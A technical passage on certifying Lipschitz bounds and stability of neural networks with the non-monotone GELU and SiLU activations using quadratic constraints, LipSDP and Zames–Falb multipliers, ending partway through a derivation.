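# Non-monotone smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU in quadratic-constraint analysis

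## GELU, SiLU and the language of quadratic constraints

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The input to φ at each neuron is called that neuron's pre-activation. Networks are hard to analyse because of their activation functions, since the matrix steps are linear and easy to analyse exactly.

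Quadratic-constraint analysis replaces the exact curve of an activation function φ with a few quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything proved from these inequalities alone must also hold for the real network. A computer can search for such a proof by solving a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem with conditions on the eigenvalues of matrices. The idea comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that proves feedback systems stable when a component is nonlinear or uncertain.

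A successful search yields a certificate, which is a proof that covers every input in some set, not just the inputs tested. A certificate might prove that an image's classification stays the same under any perturbation below a given size. Another common kind bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, measured here in the Euclidean norm.

Much of the theory was developed for activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU (max(0, x)), the logistic sigmoid and tanh. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mostly use other activations. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, as the most common activation in transformers, especially the GPT series and vision transformers. SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit, is a similar function also known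 as Swish. Both functions dip below zero for moderate negative inputs and return towards zero for more negative ones, so both decrease over part of their domain. How much this complicates the analysis depends on a few constants, and some of their published values are wrong.

### How an analyst certifies a network

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes the procedure for feedforward networks. The first step is to replace the activation function φ with a set of quadratic constraints, which are quadratic inequalities that every input-output pair of φ satisfies. The points that satisfy these constraints form a region containing the graph of φ. Replacing the graph with this region loses information, but it doesn't rule out any behavior of the real network.

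The next step is the S-procedure, a way to prove one quadratic inequality from others by adding them with non-negative weights. It uses three quadratic expressions in the same variables. The first is non-negative whenever the network's input lies in the allowed set. The second is non-negative whenever the activations obey their constraints. The third is at most zero exactly when the output is safe. If the sum of all three is at most zero everywhere, then the output is safe for every allowed input, because the first two expressions are non-negative there and the third must therefore be at most zero. The weights inside the first two expressions are the multipliers, which the analyst or the solver may choose within their sign limits.

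The remaining step is to check that a quadratic expression is at most zero everywhere, which means that its matrix must be negative semidefinite, with no positive eigenvalue. Since the multipliers enter that matrix linearly, the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard solvers handle efficiently.

A single ReLU neuron, y = max(0, x), shows the whole method. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx and whose outputs differ by Δy. ReLU always satisfies

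Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0,

because the output moves in the same direction as the input and never further. This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality on the differences between any two input-output pairs. The aim is to prove Δy² ≤ L²Δx² for the smallest possible L. The S-procedure looks for a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that

L²Δx² − Δy² − 2λΔy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0

for all real Δx and Δy, including pairs that no ReLU would ever produce. The left side has the symmetric matrix with rows (L², −λ) and (−λ, 2λ − 1), so the search is an LMI in the two unknowns L² and λ. Choosing λ = 1 and L = 1 turns the left side into (Δx − Δy)², which is never negative. The certificate is therefore L = 1, and no smaller value could be right, since ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs. LipSDP, a semidefinite programme that Fazlyab and others published in 2019, carries out this calculation for a whole network,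 with a multiplier for each neuron and the weight matrices linking one layer's differences to the next.

A failed search does not show whether the network is safe. As Fazlyab and colleagues point out, an over-approximation can lead to false alarms about a safe network, but it cannot certify an unsafe one as safe. The second guarantee holds only if the inequalities are true of the φ that the network uses.

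### Chords, sectors and monotonicity

The most useful inequalities come from slopes. Pick two points on the graph of φ and join them with a straight line. This line is a chord, and its slope is Δy/Δx. The slope interval [α, β] is the range that contains the slope of every chord, with α the lower limit and β the upper limit. A number s lies between α and β exactly when (s − α)(s − β) ≤ 0. Put s = Δy/Δx and multiply by Δx², and the slope interval becomes an incremental quadratic constraint:

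(Δy − αΔx)(Δy − βΔx) ≤ 0.

With α = 0 and β = 1 this is the ReLU inequality used above.

Three cases confirm those limits for ReLU. The chord has slope 1 between two positive inputs and slope 0 between two negative ones. If x is positive and y is negative, the slope is x/(x − y), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a differentiable φ, the tightest slope interval runs from the smallest value of φ′ to the largest. This is because every chord slope equals the derivative at some point between the two inputs, by the mean value theorem, and every derivative is a limit of chord slopes.

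A function is monotone if it never decreases, which is the same as having a slope interval with α ≥ 0. ReLU just meets this condition, with α = 0.

A sector bound is weaker than a slope bound because it constrains only the chords that start at the origin. The sector is the range of φ(x)/x. For ReLU, this ratio is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so the sector is [0, 1] and the graph lies on its boundary. If φ(0) = 0, the sector always lies inside the slope interval, but it can be much narrower, because a curve can oscillate steeply while staying between two lines through the origin.

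A Lipschitz bound requires the slope interval because it compares two arbitrary inputs, whereas a sector bound only compares an input with zero. Fazlyab and colleagues relate the two notions by noting that if φ has slope interval [α, β], then the shifted function φ(x + c) − φ(c) lies in the sector [α, β] for every c, so the same sector bound holds when measured from any point on the curve.

The paper's definition of a slope interval does not restrict the sign of α, so it allows functions that decrease. However, the paper also states that all activation functions in common use are gradients of convex functions. This is true of every function it lists, from ReLU to softmax, but not of GELU and SiLU, because in one dimension the gradient of a convex function must be monotone.

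### The two functions and their slopes

The definitions are

GELU(x) = xΦ(x) and SiLU(x) = xσ(x).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic sigmoid. Both increase smoothly from 0 to 1, so each activation multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. The output is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to 0 when x is large and negative. ReLU is the limiting case in which the factor jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

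GELU's slope range takes a few lines of calculus. Write p(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) for the normal density. (Many papers call it φ, which here stands for the activation.) The product rule gives

GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + x·p(x).

Since p′(x) = −x·p(x), the second derivative is p(x)(2 − x²), which *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) writes in factored form as p(x)(√2 − x)(√2 + x). The density is always positive. The slope therefore rises between −√2 and √2 and falls outside that stretch. A complete argument also has to look at the far ends, and Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, do so: the slope tends to 0 on the left and to 1 on the right, so neither end beats the turning points. The maximum is

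Φ(√2) + √2·p(√2) = ½(1 + erf 1) + 1/(e√π) ≈ 1.128904,

where erf is the error function, and the minimum, at −√2, is about −0.128904.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, work out the SiLU case. The derivative is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and its turning points satisfy x·tanh(x/2) = 2. This equation has no solution in elementary functions, but numerically x ≈ ±2.39936. Substituting the condition into the derivative gives a maximum of ½ + x/4, or about 1.099839. The minimum is about −0.099839.

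In both cases the two limits add up to 1, and there is a short reason. The normal distribution is symmetric, so Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1, and the sigmoid has the same property. Hence, for either activation,

φ(x) − φ(−x) = x·(Φ(x) + Φ(−x)) = x,

with σ in place of Φ for SiLU. Differentiate both sides and the result is

φ′(x) + φ′(−x) = 1.

The function's slopes at x and −x sum to 1. Its largest slope therefore occurs at the negative of a point where its slope is smallest, so α + β = 1.

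Because of this symmetry, GELU has a negative slope at −x exactly when its slope at x is above 1. For GELU and SiLU, then, decreasing on one side of zero and stretching differences on the other are the same defect. *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026) remarks that standard smooth activations tend to be expansive, with Lipschitz constants above 1, and proposes a smooth replacement whose constant is exactly 1. The remark fits GELU and SiLU but not every smooth activation, since Luo and colleagues prove a constant of exactly 1 for tanh and softplus.

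The same identity splits each function into a straight line and a symmetric remainder. Because φ(x) − φ(−x) = x, subtracting x/2 from φ leaves an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x:

GELU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·erf(x/√2)

SiLU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·tanh(x/2)

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

Seen this way, each of the three activations is the same line plus a V-shaped curve, which is sharp for ReLU and rounded for GELU and SiLU. The slopes of the V range over [−0.5, 0.5] for ReLU, about [−0.629, 0.629] for GELU and about [−0.600, 0.600] for SiLU. A rounded V is flat at the bottom but approaches the sharp V further out, so it must be steeper than the sharp V for part of the way, which produces the excess slope.

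We find each function's minimum by setting its derivative to zero. For SiLU, this gives x(1 − σ(x)) = −1, which holds at x ≈ −1.2785. The function's value there is xσ(x) = x − x(1 − σ(x)) = x + 1 ≈ −0.2785. We have to solve for GELU's minimum numerically, and it is about −0.170, at x ≈ −0.752.

| Function | Slope interval [α, β] | Where the slope is lowest and highest | Minimum value | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
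| ReLU | [0, 1] | all x < 0; all x > 0 | 0, for all x ≤ 0 | [0, 1] |
| GELU | [−0.1289, 1.1289] | −1.4142; 1.4142 | −0.1700 at −0.7518 | [0, 1] |
| SiLU | [−0.0998, 1.0998] | −2.3994; 2.3994 | −0.2785 at −1.2785 | [0, 1] |

GELU's dip is shallower than SiLU's but steeper. Slope constraints depend on steepness, so on this measure GELU is worse behaved, even though its graph stays closer to ReLU's. GELU decreases everywhere to the left of −0.752 and SiLU everywhere to the left of −1.278, although far to the left the slope is so close to zero that it hardly matters. An analyst who knows that a neuron's pre-activation stays inside some range can often use a narrower interval than the ones in the table.

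The last column is easy to misread when working with sectors. Dividing GELU by x gives Φ(x), and dividing SiLU by x gives σ(x). Both ratios stay between 0 and 1, so both functions have the sector [0, 1], just like ReLU. The sector bounds only the slopes of lines from the origin to the graph, and these are positive even for negative inputs, because the output is negative too. A chord between two points on the left can still slope down. Between x = −3 and x = −0.752, for example, GELU falls from about −0.004 to about −0.170, a chord slope of roughly −0.07. Using the sector [0, 1] as a slope interval therefore wrongly assumes that the functions never decrease.

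Multiplying out the brackets shows that the slope constraint uses the two limits only through their sum and product. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) tabulates both for the activations in PyTorch and lists a sum of 1 and a product of about −0.1455 for GELU. The product is about −0.1098 for SiLU and 0 for ReLU. With GELU's values, the smallest L that the one-neuron calculation above can certify is β, about 1.1289.

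### Wrong constants and why they matter

The upper limit on GELU's slope can be found with first-year calculus, but published papers give several different values. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) correctly finds that the slope peaks at x = √2, but evaluates it there as e/√(2π), about 1.084. Magarshak (2026), in *LAWS*, gives about 1.083, which is the slope at x = 1, where it is still rising. Truong (2026), in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, gives an upper bound of 1.1 and credits it to the 2016 paper that introduced GELU. *CertViT* (2023), a paper on certifying vision transformers, reads 1.12 off a plot and multiplies it into the bound for each layer that uses GELU.

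Between x = 1.3 and x = 1.5, GELU rises from 1.1742 to 1.3998, a slope of about 1.128, so all claims that its slope never exceeds 1 are false.

The value in *LipsFormer* (2023), 1.0998, comes from a different kind of error. The paper uses the approximation GELU(x) ≈ xσ(1.702x). The derivative of xσ(cx) at x is the derivative of SiLU at cx, so changing c moves the extreme slopes along the axis without altering their size. The approximation therefore has SiLU's slope interval for any c, and its constant is 1.0998 to four decimals. This constant is correct for a network that runs the approximation, but not for one that runs GELU itself.

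The same caution applies to the other popular shortcut, which many software libraries offer:

GELU(x) ≈ (x/2)(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))).

This function keeps the symmetry, because the expression inside tanh changes sign with x, so its slope limits still add up to 1. Its largest slope, found numerically, is about 1.12899, near x = 1.42. This is slightly above the 1.12890 of exact GELU, so the exact function's constant is not a valid bound for the approximation.

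Whether β is too large or too small matters far more than the size of the error. An overly large β makes the region around the curve wider than necessary, so the certificate is looser but still valid. For instance, Fazlyab and colleagues' 2019 paper lists a slope interval of [0, 1] for the sigmoid, although Luo and colleagues prove that its slope never exceeds ¼. If β is too small, the inequality fails for some pairs of inputs that the network can receive. The S-procedure then starts from a false premise, so the certificate is unsound and may give a bound that the network violates. The solver cannot detect the problem, because the true curve never enters the computation. The same list makes this error for the ELU activation, giving [0, 1] for every positive value of its parameter a. The slope just left of zero approaches a, so the interval is wrong whenever a is above 1.

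An error in the activation's Lipschitz constant compounds with depth. The simplest Lipschitz bound for a network is the product, over all layers, of the activation's constant and the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Using 1.083 in place of 1.1289 understates each factor by about 4 per cent, so over twelve GELU layers the product is too small by a factor of about 1.65. With CertViT's 1.12, the shortfall over twelve layers is about 10 per cent. The published bounds may still lie above the network's true Lipschitz constant, since product bounds usually have a lot of slack, but the calculation no longer guarantees it. The consequences are most direct in Magarshak's design, which uses the model's Lipschitz constant to decide how far a query may lie from a stored one before the full model must replace a substitute that needs less compute. If the constant is too small, that radius is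 too large.

Luo and colleagues confirm their constants by gradient ascent on the slope, which is a sensible test for gross errors. But ascent only finds slopes that the function attains, so it can underestimate the maximum, and a certificate requires an upper bound. One remedy is to sample the derivative on a fine grid and add an allowance for variation between samples. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* shows that the second derivative of exact GELU stays between about −0.11 and 0.80. With grid spacing h, the allowance therefore need not exceed 0.4h. The tanh version needs its own second-derivative bound, and both versions need a separate argument for the tails.

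Rounded slope bounds also need checking. The familiar four-decimal values, 1.1289 for GELU and 1.0998 for SiLU, are slightly below the true maxima of 1.128904 and 1.099839. For use in a solver, α should be rounded down and β up. The interval [−0.129, 1.129] is safe for both GELU and its tanh approximation, and [−0.1, 1.1] is safe for SiLU.

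## The slope constraint when the lower limit is negative

An analyst can use GELU or SiLU directly in a semidefinite programme with the safe slope intervals given above. One coefficient of the slope constraint is zero for ReLU but non-zero when α is negative, and its sign makes the LMI harder to satisfy. The proof behind LipSDP still holds for negative α, although the paper that introduced LipSDP excludes negative α in its first definition.

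### From chords to a matrix

The slope constraint (Δy − αΔx)(Δy − βΔx) ≤ 0 holds whatever the signs of α and β. Expanding the brackets and multiplying by −2 gives

−2αβΔx² + 2(α + β)ΔxΔy − 2Δy² ≥ 0.

The left side is a quadratic form in Δx and Δy whose symmetric matrix has rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2). Since α + β = 1 for ReLU, SiLU and GELU, their matrices differ only in the top-left entry, which is 0 for ReLU, about 0.220 for SiLU and about 0.291 for GELU. Papers that deal only with slopes between 0 and 1, such as *LipKernel* (2024), use 0 for that entry.

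The determinant of this matrix is −(β − α)². It is negative whenever α is below β, regardless of the sign of α, so the matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A constraint needs both to be useful, because without a negative eigenvalue it would permit every pair (Δx, Δy), and without a positive one it would exclude nearly all of them.

Completing the square gives an equivalent form with a centre c and a radius r:

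|Δy − cΔx| ≤ r|Δx|, where c = (α + β)/2 and r = (β − α)/2.

For all three activations, c is exactly ½, so the constraint becomes |Δy − Δx/2| ≤ r|Δx|, where r is the Lipschitz constant of the V-shaped remainder from the previous section. The value of r is 0.5 for ReLU, about 0.600 for SiLU and about 0.629 for GELU. The lower limit α = c − r is negative exactly when r > c, which is true for SiLU and GELU but not for ReLU.

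The permitted pairs (Δx, Δy) fill a double wedge between the lines Δy = αΔx and Δy = βΔx. ReLU's wedge spans 45 degrees, from the horizontal axis to the diagonal. GELU's spans about 56 degrees because it extends 7 degrees below the axis and 3.5 degrees past the diagonal.

The part below the axis is new. ReLU's constraint, Δy² ≤ ΔxΔy, rules it out. For GELU the constraint reads

Δy² ≤ ΔxΔy + 0.1455Δx²,

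and the extra term lets Δx and Δy have opposite signs, down to Δy ≈ −0.129Δx. GELU needs this room. Between x = −2 and x = −1 its value falls from about −0.046 to about −0.159, so Δx = 1 and Δy ≈ −0.113. This pair satisfies GELU's constraint and violates ReLU's.

### The cost inside the LMI

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ for which some diagonal matrix T, with a non-negative multiplier for each neuron, makes the following block matrix negative semidefinite:

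- top row: −2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI and (α + β)W₀ᵀT
- bottom row: (α + β)TW₀ and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁

The certified Lipschitz bound is then √ρ.

Both diagonal blocks must be negative semidefinite. For the lower-right block, this means that 2T must be large enough to outweigh W₁ᵀW₁. The sign of α matters in the upper-left block. If α = 0, the block's first term vanishes, leaving −ρI for every T. If α is positive, the term is negative, so larger multipliers make the block more negative. If α is negative, the term is positive and grows in proportion to T, so ρ must be large enough to offset it. Shrinking T towards zero can't remove this term, because T must still satisfy the lower-right condition.

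In deeper networks the same cost recurs at every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, write LipSDP with p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2, and with the signs reversed, so that their matrix must be positive definite. The diagonal block for hidden layer i is

Λᵢ + pWᵢ₊₁ᵀΛᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁,

where Λᵢ holds that layer's multipliers and Wᵢ₊₁ the weights leading to the next. When p = 0, the block contains only the layer's own multipliers. When p is negative, the next layer's multipliers subtract from it, so large multipliers in one layer call for larger ones in the layer before. The chain ends at the input, whose block is I + pW₁ᵀΛ₁W₁. The identity matrix there doesn't scale with anything, so it puts a ceiling on the multipliers of the first hidden layer.

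Anyone who uses this form should compute p and m directly from the slope limits. For leaky ReLU, whose slope is γ for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, Xu and Sivaranjani give p = (γ + 1)/2 and m = (1 + γ²)/2. The correct values are p = γ and m = (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.1, the printed values produce an inequality that no pair with Δx ≠ 0 satisfies, so the S-procedure could yield a bound that is far too small.

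### What the founding papers assumed

In the LipSDP paper, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) define slope restriction with 0 ≤ α < β and say that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy it for some such α and β. GELU, which dates from 2016, does not, because its chord from x = −2 to x = −1 has a negative slope, −0.113.

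The companion paper on safety verification allows any α ≤ β, but in it Fazlyab and colleagues describe all common activations as gradients of convex functions, as noted in the previous section. GELU is a counterexample to this too. The second derivative of its antiderivative is GELU′, which is about −0.129 at x = −√2, so the antiderivative is not convex. Adding 0.0645x² to the antiderivative would make it convex.

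Both remarks are descriptions of the activations then in favour, and later papers disagree on whether to keep them. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, keep the condition 0 ≤ α and call activation functions monotonically increasing. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, drop it without comment. They take α and β to be the smallest and largest values of φ′ over the range of interest, whatever their signs, and use the same matrix with a diagonal multiplier. Their lemma for smooth activations therefore covers GELU as it stands. *ECLipsE* (2024) also omits the sign condition, which makes its statement that slope restriction holds for all common activations true of GELU, though its examples all have α = 0 and β = 1. (The *ECLipsE* algorithm itself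 does assume α = 0.)

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) has the clearest treatment. It lists slope restriction and monotonicity as separate properties and gives a quadratic constraint for each. The monotone constraint is the slope constraint with the lower limit set to zero. However, the paper keeps an assumption from the monotone case. It states that a slope-restricted function with φ(0) = 0 is also sector bounded, and the paper's sectors start at 0. This doesn't follow when the lower limit is negative. For example, sin x has slopes between −1 and 1, but sin(4)/4 is negative. GELU and SiLU do have the sector [0, 1], but their slope limits alone don't guarantee it.

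Control theorists studying recurrent networks had dropped the assumption of monotone activations more than a decade before LipSDP. A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back as inputs, often after a delay, and the usual aim is to prove that its state settles at an equilibrium. Liu, Wang and Liu (2006), in *Global exponential stability of generalized recurrent neural networks*, derived LMI conditions for this without assuming that activations are differentiable or strictly monotone. Dropping only strict monotonicity might only allow flat stretches like ReLU's, but *Design of exponential state estimators for neural networks with mixed time delays* (2007) explicitly takes activations to be "neither monotonic, nor differentiable, nor bounded". Li, Sun and colleagues (2008), in *LMI-based asymptotic stability analysis of neural networks with time-varying delays*, make the same assumption.

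By 2017 this literature stated the signs of the slope limits explicitly. *Enhanced robust finite-time passivity for Markovian jumping discrete-time BAM neural networks* bounds every chord slope between two constants and notes that they may be positive, negative or zero. Part of the motivation is that an amplifier in a real circuit may not have a monotone response. The paper collects the products and half-sums of the limits in diagonal matrices. These are the same p and m that Xu and Sivaranjani use for feedforward networks. A negative lower limit was therefore familiar in one branch of neural-network analysis when the LipSDP paper ruled it out in another.

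### Why the LipSDP proof still works

The definition excludes GELU, but the theorem may still hold for it. For a single hidden layer, the proof in the appendix of the LipSDP paper is short enough to check line by line.

If two inputs differ by Δx, the biases cancel and the hidden pre-activations differ by W₀Δx. We denote the resulting difference in the hidden layer's outputs by Δh. Each neuron's input and output differences satisfy the slope constraint, provided only that the chord slopes of φ lie in [α, β].

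Next, multiply each neuron's constraint by its multiplier and add them up:

−2αβ(W₀Δx)ᵀT(W₀Δx) + 2(α + β)(W₀Δx)ᵀTΔh − 2ΔhᵀTΔh ≥ 0.

A weighted sum of inequalities is valid if the weights are non-negative, so the signs of the multipliers in T matter here, not the signs of α and β.

Now suppose the LMI holds. Multiplying its matrix on both sides by the stacked vector of Δx and Δh shows that the expression above, plus ‖W₁Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖², is at most zero. Since the expression itself is at least zero, it follows that

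‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

The vector W₁Δh is the difference between the two network outputs, so √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. No step of the proof uses α ≥ 0. The same argument works for several layers, with all the hidden differences stacked into one vector.

Elsewhere in the paper, Fazlyab and colleagues use the condition α ≥ 0 to interpret the slope limits, since a function with α > 0 is strongly monotone and its antiderivative is strongly convex. They also quote a theorem about gradients of convex functions to handle softmax, which mixes its inputs and so can't be treated one neuron at a time. An activation that acts on each neuron separately needs neither this interpretation nor the theorem.

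T must be diagonal. The original theorem also allowed multipliers that couple different neurons, but Pauli and colleagues disproved that version with ReLU and tanh counterexamples, so the flaw does not come from non-monotonicity. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the corrected theorem with general slope limits and a diagonal T, which is the version to use for GELU and SiLU.

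### One neuron, solved by hand

The smallest example shows how the solver handles the new cost. Set both weights to 1, so that the network is just φ, and write t for the single multiplier. With α + β = 1, the LMI requires the matrix with rows (−2αβt − ρ, t) and (t, 1 − 2t) to be negative semidefinite. The off-diagonal entries rule out t = ½, so t must be larger, and the determinant condition then gives

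ρ ≥ t²/(2t − 1) − 2αβt.

Minimising the right side over t > ½ gives the best certificate. For ReLU, the bound is the first term alone. A negative α loosens the bound by adding the second term, which increases with t.

Substituting u = 2t − 1 turns the right side into

r²u + 1/(4u) + ½ − αβ.

The first two terms have a constant product, r²/4, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at u = 1/(2r), where they add up to r. Because −αβ = r² − ¼, the minimum is r² + r + ¼ = (r + ½)². Since r + ½ = β, the smallest ρ is β², and the certified Lipschitz constant is β.

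| Activation | Best multiplier t | t²/(2t − 1) | Cost −2αβt | Smallest ρ | Certified bound √ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SiLU | 0.917 | 1.008 | 0.201 | 1.210 | 1.0998 |
| GELU | 0.898 | 1.013 | 0.261 | 1.274 | 1.1289 |

For GELU, the solver reduces the multiplier t from ReLU's value of 1 to about 0.898. This raises the first term by 0.013 but lowers the second by about 0.030. Keeping t = 1 would still give a valid but slightly looser certificate of about 1.136.

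No valid bound can be smaller than 1.1289 here, because GELU reaches that slope at x = √2. The LMI gives the same constant that Luo and colleagues obtain by calculus, so the relaxation is exact for one neuron. The S-procedure is generally exact with a single quadratic constraint, but this property doesn't carry over to networks with many neurons.

A one-neuron test also cannot detect an error in α when α + β ≥ 0. Repeating the calculation without assuming α + β = 1 gives the best multiplier as t = β/(β − α) and the smallest ρ as β² again, so α affects the multiplier but not the bound. For GELU, the interval [0, 1.129] therefore gives the right bound in a one-neuron test even though its lower limit is wrong. A two-neuron network can reveal the error. For example, φ(x + √2) − φ(x − √2) has slope β − α ≈ 1.258 at x = 0, but LipSDP with the interval [0, 1.129] would certify a bound of 1.129.

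### Training with the LMI as a constraint

So far we have fixed the weights and solved for the multipliers. To train networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound, Pauli and colleagues instead fix the multiplier matrix T and optimise the weights. Their method alternates between gradient steps on the training loss and a semidefinite programme that finds nearby weights satisfying the LMI. They suggest taking T from a LipSDP run on a network trained for the same task in the usual way.

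When the weights are unknowns, terms such as W₁ᵀW₁ are nonlinear. The standard remedy is the Schur complement. If C is positive definite, the block matrix with rows (A, Bᵀ) and (B, C) is positive semidefinite exactly when A − BᵀC⁻¹B is. A quadratic term with a minus sign can therefore be replaced by extra rows and columns in which the weights appear linearly.

The sign of α decides whether this remedy applies. Reversing all signs in the one-layer LMI gives a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, with diagonal blocks

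L²I + 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ and 2T − W₁ᵀW₁.

The term W₁ᵀW₁ already has a minus sign. If α is positive, the term in W₀ has a plus sign, so the Schur complement can't absorb it. Pauli and colleagues note that the constraint is then not convex in the weights.

For a one-neuron network with α = 0.9, β = 1, T = 1 and L = 1, the set of weight pairs (w₀, w₁) that satisfy the constraint is not convex. The pairs (14, 0) and (0.7, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (7.35, 0.5), violates it badly.

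Pauli and colleagues set α = 0. This is safe when the true lower limit is positive, because it only widens the slope interval. GELU's lower limit is −0.129, so replacing it with 0 would narrow the interval and make the certificate unsound.

Fortunately, a negative α doesn't need the workaround. The term 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ then equals −2|αβ|W₀ᵀTW₀, which has the minus sign that the Schur complement requires. If every entry on the diagonal of T is positive, the constraint is equivalent to positive semidefiniteness of the larger matrix with these rows:

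- L²I, −(α + β)W₀ᵀT, W₀ᵀT, 0
- −(α + β)TW₀, 2T, 0, W₁ᵀ
- TW₀, 0, T/(2|αβ|), 0
- 0, W₁, 0, I

Eliminating the last two rows and columns restores the original condition. For fixed T, every entry is linear in L², W₀ and W₁, so this is an LMI in the weights and the set of permitted weights is convex. The result extends to any depth because each layer's weights enter either linearly or through a quadratic term with a minus sign. Convexity, which Pauli and colleagues lose for α > 0, therefore holds for α < 0, but the matrix gains one row and column per hidden neuron.

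Any non-negative diagonal T is valid for GELU, including one taken from a LipSDP run with ReLU's interval. But the one-neuron example shows that smaller multipliers work better for GELU, so T should come from a run that uses GELU's own limits.

The condition is also convex in the weights only while T is fixed. If the weights are fixed, it is convex in T and L², which is the ordinary LipSDP problem. If the weights and T are both free, it contains products of unknowns. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) adds a barrier to the training loss, a penalty that grows without limit as the matrix approaches the edge of the permitted set. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights and multipliers together without requiring convexity.

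Their general theorem allows slope limits of either sign, although they write out the Lipschitz constraint only for α = 0 and β = 1. Their method is fast because the constraint matrix is block-tridiagonal, meaning its non-zero blocks lie only on the diagonal and immediately beside it. Substituting GELU's limits preserves this pattern because the new terms fall only in the diagonal blocks. Training must start from weights that satisfy the constraint, and sufficiently small weights still satisfy it with GELU's limits.

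## Stability multipliers that fail without monotonicity

The proof behind LipSDP doesn't depend on the sign of the lower slope limit α, so a negative α makes its bounds looser but leaves them valid. In feedback theory, however, the strongest standard tool for slope-restricted functions, the Zames–Falb multiplier, depends on an inequality that holds only for monotone functions, and both GELU and SiLU violate it. Older tests that use only the sector still apply to them but give weaker results.

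### A linear system and a nonlinearity in a loop

Stability theory studies a loop with two parts. One part is a linear system G, which has memory. The other is a memoryless function φ, which takes G's output as its input and feeds its own output back to G. Control theorists call this a Lur'e system. A recurrent neural network has the same form, with the weights and the stored state in G and the activation functions in φ. Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, study the discrete-time version, which in the notation used here is

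s(k+1) = As(k) + Bw(k), x(k) = Cs(k) + Dw(k), w(k) = φ(x(k)).

The vector s is the state, x holds the pre-activations, and φ acts on each entry of x. The aim is to prove that s tends to zero from every starting point.

The proof uses an energy function V = sᵀPs, where the solver chooses the positive definite matrix P. It adds to the change in V over one time step a quadratic form in x and w that is never negative when w = φ(x). If the total is negative for every non-zero combination of s and w, then V falls at each step and the state converges to zero. This condition is again an LMI, now in P and the multipliers. Each extra quadratic constraint that φ satisfies gives the solver more freedom in choosing the quadratic form, so it can prove more loops stable.

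Textbooks usually stop at the circle and Popov criteria, which assume only that φ lies in a sector. In the tutorial *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, Turner (2021) points out that these tests can be quite conservative because the proof has to cover every function in the sector. Slope limits describe a smaller class of functions, but using them requires comparing the values of φ at different times, which Zames–Falb multipliers do.

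### The Zames–Falb theorem

Turner credits the idea to R. O'Shea, who published it before Zames and Falb worked out the precise mathematics in 1968. Wang, Carrasco and Heath (2017), in *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers*, state the discrete-time theorem for a single φ with negative feedback, so that x = −Gφ(x) when no outside signal enters the loop. Suppose that G is stable, φ(0) = 0, and φ has slope interval [0, β]. Choose a number hᵢ ≥ 0 for each non-zero time shift i, with a total below 1, and form the filter

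M(z) = 1 − Σ hᵢz⁻ⁱ.

The loop is stable if

Re{M(z)(1 + βG(z))} > 0 for every complex z with |z| = 1.

Each such z represents one frequency, and G(z) is the factor by which G scales and delays a wave of that frequency. The loop is stable if outside signals with finite total energy produce only finite-energy signals in it. The filter M, called the multiplier, exists only in the proof, so it may use future as well as past values of a signal. If φ is odd, meaning φ(−x) = −φ(x), the hᵢ may also be negative, provided their absolute values sum to less than 1, but GELU and SiLU aren't odd.

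The theorem rests on one inequality. For a monotone φ with φ(0) = 0, any finite-energy sequence xₖ and any shift i,

Σ xₖφ(xₖ) ≥ Σ xₖ₋ᵢφ(xₖ).

Pairing each output with its own input gives at least as large a sum as pairing it with the input from i steps earlier.

Turner proves the continuous-time version with integrals, and the same argument works for sums. Let F be the antiderivative of φ with F(0) = 0. Since φ never decreases, F is convex and its graph lies above each of its tangents. For any two numbers a and b this gives

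(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b).

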